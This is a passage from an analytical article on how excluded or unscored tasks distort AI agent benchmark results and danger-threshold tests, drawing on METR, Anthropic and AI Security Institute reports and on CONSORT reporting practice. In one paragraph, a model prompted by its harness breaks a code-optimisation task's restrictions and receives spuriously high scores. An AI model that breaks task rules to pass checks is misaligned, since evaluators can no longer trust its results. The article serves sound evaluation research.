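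Zhu and colleagues found that 153 of the recorded zeros came from graders that had never run. These false zeros affected ten tasks, which they dropped for every system. They also dropped an eleventh task, whose grader needed a language model that the test environment did not provide. All 189 of its recorded results were zero, even though the transcripts showed that some agents had produced the required work.

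Excluding the 11 tasks changed how the systems ranked on the heaviest workloads by points lost, rather than by success rate. With every task included, Kimi-K3 had the second-smallest loss, 19.9 points, behind Claude Opus 5. Without the 11 tasks, it lost 19.3 points but fell to fourth, because the losses for GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6-sol shrank enough to put both ahead of it. The ranking was fragile because there were only five heavy workloads and less than four points separated these three systems after the exclusions.

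Zhu and colleagues had checked each task by running its reference solution and then the task's grader. The check missed the fault because some reference solutions installed pytest, a testing program that the graders needed. An agent had no reason to install it, so its work went ungraded. One task passed the check and still produced 50 false zeros. Evaluators should also run the grader in an environment where only an agent has worked.

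For each of the ten tasks, Zhu and colleagues removed every result, including those where the grader had worked. Keeping only the valid results would have left each system with a different set, partly by chance. To show how much this can matter, they tried another exclusion rule. The last column below drops from each system's results the tasks it failed every time when working on them alone.

| System | Points lost, same tasks for all | Points lost, own zero-score tasks also dropped |
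|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 15.7 | 26.8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 18.1 | 25.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 19.3 | 24.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.7 | 32.7 |

GLM-5.3 falls from second place to fourth. Of the 16 tasks on which at least one system scored zero, another system had solved 12, so most of those zeros probably reflect real weaknesses. Zhu and colleagues kept the tasks in their main results.

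### METR's change of harness

METR changed its harness and many of its tasks at the same time, but ran enough comparisons to study the two changes separately. It reports a time horizon instead of a success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert and fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Adding many short tasks would raise a model's success rate, but would not necessarily change its time horizon.

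In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1 and moved from its own harness, Vivaria, to Inspect. The suite grew from 170 to 228 tasks, with 73 additions and 15 removals. METR says it generally removed or edited tasks because of confusing descriptions, loopholes or scoring errors, so the new harness does not appear to have caused the removals.

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in the earlier version. It left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because they would have required major changes to the harness software that handles tool calls. Others were no longer available, or had been too far behind the best models at release to affect the trend.

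For three models, METR ran both task suites in both harnesses. These are the estimated time horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, changing the harness lowered the estimate by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raised it by 3 minutes on the new ones. Changing the tasks raised it by 22 minutes in Vivaria and 41 minutes in Inspect. The change of tasks therefore mattered more for o3, although the confidence intervals are wide. METR also concluded that the change of tasks mattered more for its estimates in general.

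METR also compared the harnesses task by task on the old suite, using five models. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, while the other three models showed no significant difference. Results differed significantly between the harnesses on only three individual tasks. A task-by-task comparison can detect a small harness effect that would be hidden by the uncertainty in two separate time horizons.

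The new version also changed the apparent speed of progress. For models released since 2023, the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The two trends also cover somewhat different sets of models.

The choice of tasks still matters when the curve allows for the length of each task, because adjusting for human time corrects only part of the difference between two task sets. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) partly explains why. Using the 228 tasks and results from 26 AI systems, Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Above and below that range, it rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time.

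METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake in its calculation had reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also added far longer and more open-ended tasks. Comparing a horizon from that update with one from January would again mix a change in the model with a change in the test.

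### Scoring on shared tasks

The simplest remedy is to compare agents only on the tasks that both harnesses ran and scored. This requires results for each task, because totals don't show which successes to remove. For EnIGMA and Palisade's agent, the shared set is Palisade's 85 tasks. With a list of EnIGMA's successes, a reader could replace the range of 57 to 72 with an exact count of its successes on those tasks.

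Scores on the same tasks also allow a more sensitive test of whether a lead is due to chance, based only on the tasks that one agent solved and the other failed. Suppose EnIGMA solved 72 of the 85, the result most favourable to it. Palisade's agent failed four tasks, and EnIGMA could have solved anywhere from none to all of those, so the split could range from 9 to 0 to 13 to 4 in Palisade's favour. If each of these tasks were equally likely to favour either agent, a split at least as uneven would occur 0.4% of the time in the first case and 4.9% in the second. The lead is therefore probably real for the two set-ups as tested, although one of them had five attempts.

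Evaluators also have to check that tasks with the same name are the same. Time Horizon 1.1 kept 155 of METR's original 170 tasks but changed the definitions of 40, leaving only 115 unchanged. Zhu and colleagues guard against such changes in AOS-Bench by matching the task's identifier and a digital fingerprint of its instructions. The fingerprint won't detect a repaired grader or a dead server, so a full match would also need to cover the grader and any servers the task uses.

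Task-level results can also reveal faults in a harness. In February, METR (2026) compared its usual harnesses with two commercial ones, running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. It read the transcripts for tasks on which the commercial harness did much worse, and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. After METR rescored those runs, neither model's time horizon differed significantly between harnesses. METR describes reading transcripts only for tasks on which the commercial harnesses did badly, so a fault that lowered scores in its usual harnesses could have gone unnoticed.

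Even a shared set of tasks can contain broken ones. Zhu and colleagues found three AOS-Bench tasks whose graders all check the same output file. When two of these tasks appear in one workload, the file can hold only one answer at the end, so no system can pass both. They estimate that this lowers every system's success rate on the medium workloads by at least 3.9 to 6.4 points, without changing the systems' ranking. So shared tasks can give a fair ranking even when every success rate is too low.

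The main drawback of comparing agents only on tasks that every harness can run is that the shared set can become small or unusual. Each additional harness can only shrink it, and one without a browser would remove every website task. Comparing agents two at a time keeps more tasks, but each comparison can use a different set. Agent A could then beat B, B could beat C, and C could beat A, leaving no consistent ranking.

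### Standardising the task mix

If two agents have few tasks in common, an evaluator can instead adjust both scores to the same mix of tasks. Epidemiologists do this when they compare death rates in countries with younger and older populations. The method reweights results by category, just as an evaluator can do to correct one agent's score for missing tasks, but it uses the same weights for every agent. Suppose a planned set has 60 easy and 40 hard tasks, and two agents run different parts of it.

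| Agent | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Success rate on run tasks | Standardised rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45/60 (75%) | 4/20 (20%) | 61% | 53% |
| B | 32/40 (80%) | 12/40 (30%) | 55% | 60% |

B does better on both kinds of task, but A has the higher overall success rate because most of the tasks it ran were easy. Standardising both rates to the planned mix of tasks puts B ahead by 7 percentage points.

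For InterCode-CTF, standardising makes little difference. Weighting GPT-4's 2023 results by the category mix of Palisade's 85 tasks raises its success rate from 40% to 41%, while the rerun on those tasks gave 47%. The category mix can't explain the other 6 points. Chance may explain some of them, but the excluded tasks were probably also harder than others in the same category, or impossible if their servers had already shut down.

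The same calculation in the other direction leaves Palisade's result at 95% for the full mix of 100 tasks. This is weak evidence about performance on binary exploitation, because the calculation uses one solved task to represent all four. Merging small categories would avoid relying on a single result, but it would treat different skills as equivalent.

The mix of tasks can also determine which agent scores higher. If agent A were better at hard tasks and agent B at easy ones, either could score higher, depending on how much weight the hard tasks got. Evaluators should therefore choose the weights before they see any results, and the mix in the planned task set is usually the natural choice.

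## Exclusions in tests against danger thresholds

A danger test usually compares one model's score with a fixed threshold, so leaving out a few tasks can change which side of the threshold the model falls on. An evaluator who only wants to rank agents can still do so fairly on an incomplete set of tasks if every agent attempted the same ones.

### Ruling a capability in or out

To rule a capability out, an evaluator needs the upper bound on the true rate to be below the threshold. To rule it in, the lower bound has to be above the threshold. With *S* tasks solved, *U* unrun, *N* planned and a threshold *T*, the rule is

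rule out if (*S* + *U*)/*N* < *T*,

rule in if *S*/*N* > *T*.

If neither condition holds, the test is inconclusive, and the evaluator has to run more of the tasks or find other evidence.

In the invented evaluation where an agent solved 44 of 100 planned tasks and 20 never ran, the agent's true success rate is between 44% and 64%. That range is above a threshold of 40% and below one of 70%, but it includes 60%, so the evaluator can't tell whether the agent reaches that threshold. The runnable-task rate of 55% would look safely below it. With 44 tasks solved, the evaluator could have ruled out a rate of 60% only if fewer than 16 tasks had been missing.

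Sampling error makes the rule harder to satisfy. If the 100 tasks represent a larger pool, the confidence interval extends to 71% and no longer rules out even the 70% threshold. Non-inferiority trials likewise require the whole interval to be better than the margin.

Counting unrun tasks as failures gives the lower bound, *S*/*N*. This is a cautious basis for concluding that a model has a capability, but not for concluding that it lacks one.

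### Harnesses that hide ability

Under-elicitation means testing a model in a way that fails to show what it can do, for instance with poor prompts, missing tools or too little time. A task the harness cannot run is an extreme case, because the model never gets to attempt it.

A harness can also greatly affect scores on tasks that do run. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that one model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, with the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's own system. Worst-case bounds would not account for a gap like this, because they allow only for tasks without a score. The upper bound therefore applies only to the model in that harness, and the model's score could exceed it in a better one.

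Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes a danger test based on a set of AI research tasks, with a rule-out threshold of 0.6. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.355 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.365, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 0.440. Anthropic suggested that the prompts might be partly responsible, since it had mainly optimised them for the older model. Even if the prompts explained the whole gap between Opus 4 and the older model, correcting them would have raised Opus 4's score by only 0.085, to 0.440, which is still below the threshold.

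Limits on time and tokens can also hide ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes outside testers' results as lower bounds on performance. The AI research tests left the model too little time for many experiments. In the hacking tests, its performance was still improving when it reached the token limit. It also failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control network within that limit. Such a failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, because an attacker could let it run longer.

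Developers can reduce the risk of under-elicitation by testing several versions of a model. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested versions from different stages of training, including some that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and compiled all their scores. This helps avoid underestimates caused by refusals or by differences between versions, but every version will fail a task that needs a tool the harness lacks.

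A harness can also inflate scores by prompting a model to break a task's rules. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) excludes two variants of a task on speeding up low-level code, both of which restricted the changes the model could make. The harness kept encouraging the model to consider whether it could do more, which often led it to break the restrictions, and the grader accepted the results. Anthropic judged the scores spuriously high. It kept a third variant with no such restrictions, on which the model's best attempt made the code 252 times faster, against a threshold of 100. This exclusion seems harmless, because Anthropic gave its reason and the model still exceeded the threshold on the remaining variant.

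### Anthropic's hard programming tasks

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether its models could do a wide range of software tasks that take an engineer two to eight hours, which it treated as an early checkpoint for autonomy. It used the SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had estimated would take more than an hour, and set the threshold at an average pass rate above 50% over ten runs. The test is now obsolete, since Claude Opus 5 has solved about nine in ten of these tasks.

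OpenAI labeled 45 tasks as part of this group. In May 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on "the 42 valid tasks".

| Model | Average solved | Success rate | Range on all 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.4/42 | 36.7% | 34.2% to 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 16.6/42 | 39.5% | 36.9% to 43.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21/45 | 46.7% | 46.7% |

Both May models would have stayed below 50% even if they had solved all three missing tasks, so excluding those tasks could not have changed either verdict.

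Anthropic did not explain what made the other three tasks invalid. They may have failed to run, since earlier that year Anthropic had named 11 SWE-bench Verified tasks that did not work on its system. But OpenAI labeled exactly 42 tasks as taking one to four hours and three as taking more than four, so the missing tasks could instead be the three longest, which would probably be harder than the rest.

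The three excluded tasks could have changed the verdict for a stronger model. A model that solved 20 of the other 42 would have a success rate of 47.6%, below the 50% threshold, but its rate on all 45 could be anywhere from 44.4% to 51.1%. Any average above 19.5 and up to 21 tasks solved would have left the same doubt. The error could also go in the other direction. A model that solved 22 of the 42 would exceed the threshold at 52.4%, but its rate on all 45 could be as low as 48.9%.

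Claude Opus 4.5 came close to that range. In November, Anthropic reported that it had solved 21 of "the 45 valid tasks", again without explaining why the number had changed. All 45 tasks now had a score, so there was nothing left to bound. On the earlier 42, the same model would have solved between 18 and 21, depending on how it did on the other three. The highest of these is exactly 50%, which still does not exceed the threshold. (If 21 is a rounded average, the result on 42 could have been slightly over.)

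The change also affects the apparent progress between the two Opus models. The published rates rise by 7.1 percentage points, while the rise on all 45 tasks is between 3.1 and 9.8 points.

Flawed graders can distort this test more than the three exclusions can. OpenAI's later audit found serious flaws in at least 16.4% of the whole benchmark, which would be about seven tasks in this group at the same rate. If no correct repair could pass those seven, a model would have to solve more than 59% of the other 38 to exceed the threshold. Having seen the answers in training would make the threshold easier to exceed, so the net effect is uncertain.

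### Scores close to a threshold

On the AI research tasks with a threshold of 0.6, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604. The score is an average that allows partial credit and gives more weight to tasks that are well made and cover important research skills. The margin was only 0.004, so a single crashed task could have changed the result. Suppose the model scored 0.6 on a task carrying 1% of the total weight. If that task had crashed instead and counted as zero, the average would have fallen to 0.598, below the threshold.

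Anthropic takes a score below 0.6 to rule out the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. A higher score calls for closer scrutiny but does not prove that a model is dangerous. For Claude Opus 4.5, that scrutiny included a survey of 18 technical staff, most of them among the company's heaviest users of its coding agent. None thought the model had reached the danger level, and Anthropic concluded that it had not. A false zero on the automated test could have made this scrutiny seem unnecessary.

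Other results were so far above a threshold that lost runs could not have changed them. In one METR task, an agent must write a program that finds near-duplicate lines in a file. Anthropic's threshold was a 20% success rate across attempts, and Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46, or 32.6%. Even if 29 more attempts had been lost and all of them would have failed, including them would have lowered the success rate only to 20%.

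### Cybench from 39 tasks to 35

Anthropic has also reported results on Cybench, the set of 40 capture-the-flag exercises from which the MOTP puzzle comes. In 2025 the company had no formal danger threshold for hacking, but it used the scores as evidence that its models lacked catastrophically risky abilities.

In both 2025 cards, Anthropic wrote that it had left out one of the 40 tasks because of "infrastructural and timing constraints". For Claude Mythos Preview, it ran 35, "due to infrastructural constraints". It does not name the missing tasks in any of these accounts.

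| Model and date of report | Tasks run | Success rate | Range on all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 39 | 56% | 55% to 57.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 39 | 82% | 80% to 82.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, April 2026 | 35 | 89% | 78% to 90% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 35 | 100% | 87.5% to 100% |

(The first row may use an easier standard than the others. Anthropic gave Opus 4's result as 22 out of 39 and wrote that its hacking tests in that report used pass@30. The other rows use pass@1.)

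Mythos Preview solved all 35 tasks in every one of ten attempts. Even if it failed the other five every time, its score on the full set would be 87.5%. The exclusions therefore make little difference to the claim that the model is good at this kind of puzzle, but they do matter for the claim that it has saturated the whole benchmark, because an eighth of the tasks were not tested.

The two rows for Claude Opus 4.5 are harder to interpret. The chart in the April 2026 report shows its success rate on Zhang and colleagues' exercises as 89%, up from 82%, after Anthropic changed the set of tasks and corrected a grading error that had marked some successful answers as wrong.

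Either the change in tasks or the grading fix could explain the whole difference. The model's average amounts to about 32 solved tasks in the first report and about 31 in the second. Assuming the 35 tasks are all among the earlier 39, the change in tasks alone would account for the rise if Opus 4.5 had solved the four dropped tasks only about a fifth of the time. The grading fix alone would account for it if the fault had lowered the model's average by about 2.5 solved tasks. The ranges on all 40 tasks overlap, so the two reports are consistent even without the fix.

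For a danger test, the grading fault is more worrying than the missing task. Anthropic disclosed the missing task, so readers of the first report could have allowed for it, but they could not have allowed for correct answers that the grader had rejected. Publishing results for each task would let readers separate the two effects by comparing the same 35 tasks before and after the fix.

### Task counts that do not match

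The report on Claude Opus 4.5 also divides hacking tasks into categories. For each category, the number of tasks described in the text differs from the total in the caption of the results chart.

| Category | Tasks in the text | Total in the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 15 | 13 |
| Cryptography | 22 | 18 |
| Attacking insecure programs on a server | 9 | 7 |
| Reverse engineering | 8 | 6 |
| Networks | 4 | 6 |
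| All | 58 | 50 |

Anthropic does not explain the differences, either in its account of the hacking tests or in the report's list of corrections. Its category results include Cybench, but the one Cybench task it did not run cannot account for the differences. Exclusions also cannot explain the difference in the network category, where the total is higher in the chart.

The task counts in the text are the same as those in the May report on Claude Opus 4, including the numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks. Both reports also say that a Claude model solved a network challenge without assistance for the first time, which can have happened only once. Anthropic therefore appears to have reused some of the May text, and the charts may reflect a newer set of tasks. That would explain why the numbers in the text and charts differ, but not which tasks Anthropic removed or added.

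To compare two models, readers need to know which tasks each score covers. In May, Claude Opus 4 solved 12 of the 15 web tasks, or 80%. It solved all 11 easy ones, one of two medium ones and neither of the hard ones. The same performance would give 12 out of 13, or 92%, if the two hard tasks were later excluded, and 10 out of 13, or 77%, if two easy ones were excluded instead. The change of tasks alone could therefore produce an apparent improvement of 12 points or a decline of three.

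The network category matters most, because Anthropic treats network challenges as key indicators of catastrophic risk. It is also the smallest in the text, with four tasks, so one missing result puts the upper and lower bounds on the success rate 25 percentage points apart.

### When exclusions change the remaining results

Worst-case bounds assume that removing some tasks does not affect how the agent does on the others. This is reasonable when each task starts in a fresh environment with its own materials. Anthropic found an exception when it tested whether models could exploit flaws in Firefox.

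Each model was given crashes in 50 categories. It had to find a crash it could turn into an attack, then use it to run its own code. Five attempts started from each category, for a total of 250. An attempt earned full marks for running code and half marks for partial control of the program.

Almost every successful run by Mythos Preview relied on the same two bugs, whichever category it started from. When Anthropic repeated the test without crashes from those two bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than before. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suggested that Sonnet 4.6 could recognise the two bugs as promising but could not exploit them. Without them, it explored the other crashes more thoroughly.

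The original test therefore underestimated Sonnet 4.6, which showed more ability once the most exploitable bugs were removed. The 250 attempts were also less varied than they look, since most of Mythos Preview's successes depended on two bugs.

### Completed runs on Zero Energy

The most recent prominent case of a missing run in a danger test involves a result showing that models have a capability. On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on attacks against the institute's hardest simulated company network. Both OpenAI models broke into it "in every completed run", while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network has no intentionally planted attack route.

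The word "completed" excludes one GPT-6 Astra run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped that run, that the model succeeded in its other 11, and that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Techkoll's *Open AI:s GPT-6 Astra tog sig in i brittiskt testnätverk* (2026) gives the same account, citing the news site The Decoder.

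Counting the lost twelfth run as a failure would lower GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 100% to 92% (11 out of 12). No plausible threshold for danger lies between those figures, so the institute's conclusion doesn't depend on that run.

A more serious concern is that the successes may not have been fair. EconoTimes reports that an early configuration error gave the models access to internal resources beyond the intended boundary, although neither model obtained login credentials. Such an error could make a break-in easier and inflate the success rate even if every run was scored. The network was also smaller than a typical company's and had no security team responding to the attack. The results are strong evidence that the models can attack this network with the access they had, but weaker evidence that they could attack a defended one.

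The lost run would have mattered much more for a model that had failed every other run. Suppose a model had failed 11 runs and an infrastructure problem had stopped the twelfth. An evaluator could drop that run and report no successes in 11 attempts, or count it as a failure and report none in 12. Either way, the missing run could have been the model's only success.

Even 12 completed failures would not show that a model is incapable of the attack, because a model that succeeds 22% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 12 times in a row. With fewer runs, a capable model is more likely to fail every time. On an earlier and easier network, the AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 30% would fail ten attempts in a row about 3% of the time, and five in a row about 17% of the time. For three older models,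 including Claude Opus 4.5, the institute's results at the largest token budget come from five runs each.

### Whether one success is enough

A natural objection to counting lost attempts is that a single success proves that a model has a capability. If an agent breaks into a hardened network once, it can break into hardened networks, and it matters little how many other attempts the evaluator lost.

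The objection holds for claims that something is possible. One genuine success would show that GPT-6 Astra can break into a particular network without human help, and no number of failed or missing runs could refute that. The evaluator still has to check that the success was genuine, since a model can remember an answer from training or benefit from a fault in the test, but that check doesn't depend on how many of the other tasks the harness could run.

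Many danger thresholds require more than a single success. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for hacking in either of two ways. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. One successful attack would not show this, so an evaluator would need to know which systems the model attempted and how it did on each. The second is to plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. A single success is much stronger evidence for that, though the plural "targets" leaves some doubt about whether attacking one network would be enough. Anthropic's checkpoint for autonomy was whether a model could "reliably complete a majority" of tasks, which is explicitly a claim about a rate.

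The difference between succeeding once and succeeding usually can be large. In its own tests, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular found that the model solved 20 of 22 narrow challenges at least once. On a harder suite that uses real software and hardware, the model's success rates were 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. On a task about improving a weaker model's performance, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.975 in its best attempt, above the threshold of 0.9, but its average score was below it.

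An attacker who can retry may not care much about the average success rate. If failed and successful attempts cost about the same, the average cost of one success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, a model that succeeded one time in ten would still cost only about $1,680 per break-in. The success rate matters more when an attacker gets only one chance, for example because a failed attempt would alert the defenders.

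When a task counts as solved after any success, losing a few attempts also matters less than losing the whole task. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a task in each attempt. Over 30 attempts, its chance of at least one success is 79%. If a server fault ruins three of those attempts, the chance falls only to 75%. But if the harness cannot run the task, the model cannot show whether it can solve it, however many attempts the evaluator planned.

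A test meant to rule out a capability should run every task. If one success would be enough to show that a model is dangerous, any task that never ran could have produced it. GPT-6 Astra solved no challenges at Elite, the top level of Irregular's harder suite. Those failures are evidence that the challenges it attempted are beyond it in that harness. Extending that conclusion to the whole level requires knowing that every Elite challenge ran and that the harness supplied the tools each one needs.

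## Reporting every task from the planned set to the score

Readers can judge an exclusion only if the evaluator reports it. Medical journals had a similar problem with clinical trials, because many reports left out basic facts about who took part and who dropped out. Since 1996, a growing number of journals have asked authors to follow CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a list of what every report of a randomised trial should contain. The latest version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), has 30 items and a diagram. It opens with the statistician Douglas Altman's remark that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done".

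### The CONSORT flow diagram and checklist

The diagram shows how many people the researchers considered for a trial, how many they randomly assigned to each group, how many received the treatment, how many were lost along the way and how many were in the main analysis. It also gives the reasons for each loss. A reader can subtract each number from the one before it to check whether any patients are missing without explanation.

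Several checklist items cover the same ground in more detail, and most carry over easily to agent evaluations.

| Item | What trial authors report | Counterpart in an agent evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Important changes after the trial began, with reasons | Tasks, graders or limits changed after the first run |
| 21b | Who is in each analysis, and in which group | Which tasks are in each denominator |
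| 21c | How they handled missing data | Whether an unscored run counts as a failure, an unknown or nothing |
| 22a | Numbers assigned, treated and analysed | Tasks planned, started and scored |
| 22b | Losses and exclusions after randomisation, with reasons | Tasks and runs lost, with reasons |
| 26 | Number analysed and number with data, for each outcome | Size of the denominator and number of valid scores |

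Items 21b and 21c are new in the 2025 version. Under item 26, a trial report should give both the number of patients analysed and the number with measurements, because the two can differ. A trial might analyse 200 patients but have measurements for only 170, and use estimates for the rest. A full-set rate has the same gap between tasks counted and tasks measured whenever its denominator includes tasks that never ran.

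The accompanying guide, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, distinguishes patients the researchers lost from patients they chose to remove. Removals deserve more suspicion, as the Anturane trial showed. Researchers who remove a patient for a "protocol deviation" have to explain what the deviation was. By that standard, Anthropic's reason for running only 35 of the 40 Cybench tasks, "infrastructural constraints", is too vague.

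The guide also advises authors to compare the patients who have results with those who don't, and to show how the conclusion changes under different assumptions about the missing results. It warns against filling each gap with a single value because this hides the uncertainty, as scoring an unrun task as zero does.

### Why the 2010 version dropped "intention to treat"

Earlier versions of CONSORT used the phrase "intention to treat" in the checklist item on numbers analysed. In the *CONSORT 2010 Statement*, Schulz, Altman and Moher (2010) removed it, calling it "a widely misused term". Trial authors instead had to report the denominator for each analysis and whether they had kept patients in their original groups.

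There was good evidence that the term "intention-to-treat" was misused. *Nonadherence to treatment protocol in published randomised controlled trials* reviews trials in four leading medical journals. The share that described an analysis as intention-to-treat rose from 48% in 1999 to 83% in 2008. Among the trials that used the term, the share that left out patients who had not received their assigned treatment rose from 13% to 22%, though this increase could be due to chance. Some statisticians had encouraged looser definitions, such as counting only patients who took at least one dose and returned for a later measurement.

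*Inconsistent Definitions for Intention-To-Treat in Relation to Missing Outcome Data* found that authors also used "intention-to-treat" for very different ways of handling missing results. In some surveys, up to 75% of the trials that reported an intention-to-treat analysis had missing outcomes. *Modified versus standard intention-to-treat reporting* advises authors to stop misusing the term and interprets the 2010 checklist as a request to describe exactly who was in each analysis. The 2025 guide still prefers intention-to-treat analysis but advises authors to avoid the labels "modified intention-to-treat" and "per protocol" and to describe the patients instead.

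AI evaluators who borrow the phrase are likely to have the same problem. Evaluators who report an "intention-to-treat success rate" could have counted crashes as failures, replaced them with new attempts or left out tasks that never started. Writing "18 of 60 planned tasks, counting 15 without a score as failures" is slightly longer but much clearer.

### Whether CONSORT improved reporting

Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) provide the largest body of evidence in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, a summary of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. They compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not, using 27 measures of complete reporting. Endorsing journals did better on 25 measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only five. Those five did not include the flow of patients through the trial, which 16 evaluations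 examined. None of the evaluations assigned journals to CONSORT at random, so stricter editors at the endorsing journals may explain the difference.

In *Reporting of participant flow diagrams in published reports of randomized trials*, Hopewell, Hirst and colleagues (2011) found flow diagrams in 62% of trial reports from endorsing journals and 29% from other journals. Of the 236 diagrams they examined from trials with the most common design, only 54% gave the number of patients in the main analysis, 33% gave reasons for leaving patients out of it, and 18 (8%) were complete.

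Much of the information missing from the diagrams was elsewhere in the reports. In a sample of 54 incomplete diagrams, about half gave the number analysed, but 94% of the reports gave it somewhere. A reviewer needed about six minutes per report to find the missing details. This supports using a standard table, since most authors evidently had the numbers but put them where readers would struggle to find them.

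Later surveys found similar results. *Reporting of flow diagrams in randomised controlled trials* covers 544 dental trials and found that 58% of reports had a diagram and 33% had a complete one. *Adherence to participant flow diagrams in trials on postoperative pain management* required only the numbers screened, randomised and analysed, an easier standard, but still found adequate reporting in just 42% of trials. That share had risen over time. *Assessment of reporting quality of randomized controlled trials*, a survey of trials on one group of dietary fibres, found that reporting of 15 of 36 items, including flow diagrams and numbers analysed, was better after the 2010 version of CONSORT appeared. A comparison of earlier and later trials can't separate the effect of CONSORT from a general improvement in research.

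CONSORT has probably helped, but asking authors for the numbers does not guarantee they will supply them. AI developers face even less pressure. A journal editor can send back a trial report with an incomplete diagram, but a developer usually publishes its own model report.

### What AI reporting guidance asks about exclusions

AI companies have promised, in their safety policies and in voluntary commitments to the White House, to test for dangerous capabilities. These tests are also a key part of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. At the time, no standard for reporting the results was in wide use. McCaslin and colleagues proposed one, STREAM, for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, and cited CONSORT as a precedent.

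STREAM asks developers for the number of test items, the number of runs, the scores that would rule a capability in or out, and the findings that would prove their conclusion wrong. Developers should also disclose whether they specified those findings in advance. The number of items is ambiguous if some never ran, since a developer could report either the number planned or the number scored.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) explains another STREAM criterion, which is more directly relevant to exclusions. Under this criterion, developers should report any departure from a benchmark's standard method, including a change to its questions. Dropping tasks changes the set of questions, so a developer following it should disclose the exclusions.

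Their example of such a departure involves the answer format. OpenAI tested its o3 model on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting, using questions with one correct choice. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. The test's creators, SecureBio, later recommended a harder version in which a model must identify every correct choice. On that version o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, so the easier format had hidden a difference of 9 percentage points. (SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it.)

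Reed and colleagues compared model reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with STREAM, a standard that all three reports predate. Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, and seven were not met even partially by any. Those seven include full details of how the developer elicited the model's abilities and concrete conditions that would overturn its conclusion. Without those conditions, readers can't tell how many tasks could be missing before the conclusion no longer held.

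Other guidance focuses on the quality of the test. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers faults in task setup and scoring. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a test with a complicated design, reduced an overestimate of performance by 33%. The paper also describes a fault in τ-bench, which counted empty responses as successes. Reporting every task would not reveal this fault, because tasks with empty responses would be listed as solved.

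TRIPOD-LLM, a guideline for reporting medical studies of language models, has an item on missing data and exclusions. In *EvidenceAgentBench*, Gumus (2026) followed it and another guideline, CHART, to report a test of agents that search the medical literature. Gumus points out that neither guideline has a dedicated item for agent harnesses, so an author could complete both checklists without listing the tools an agent had.

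Gumus's own report is a good model. It begins with 85 published reviews and gives a reason for each of the 35 exclusions. For example, 13 of the excluded records were only plans for future reviews. The remaining 50 reviews supplied 65 questions. If an agent never submitted an answer, Gumus scored the run zero and reported the number of submissions separately.
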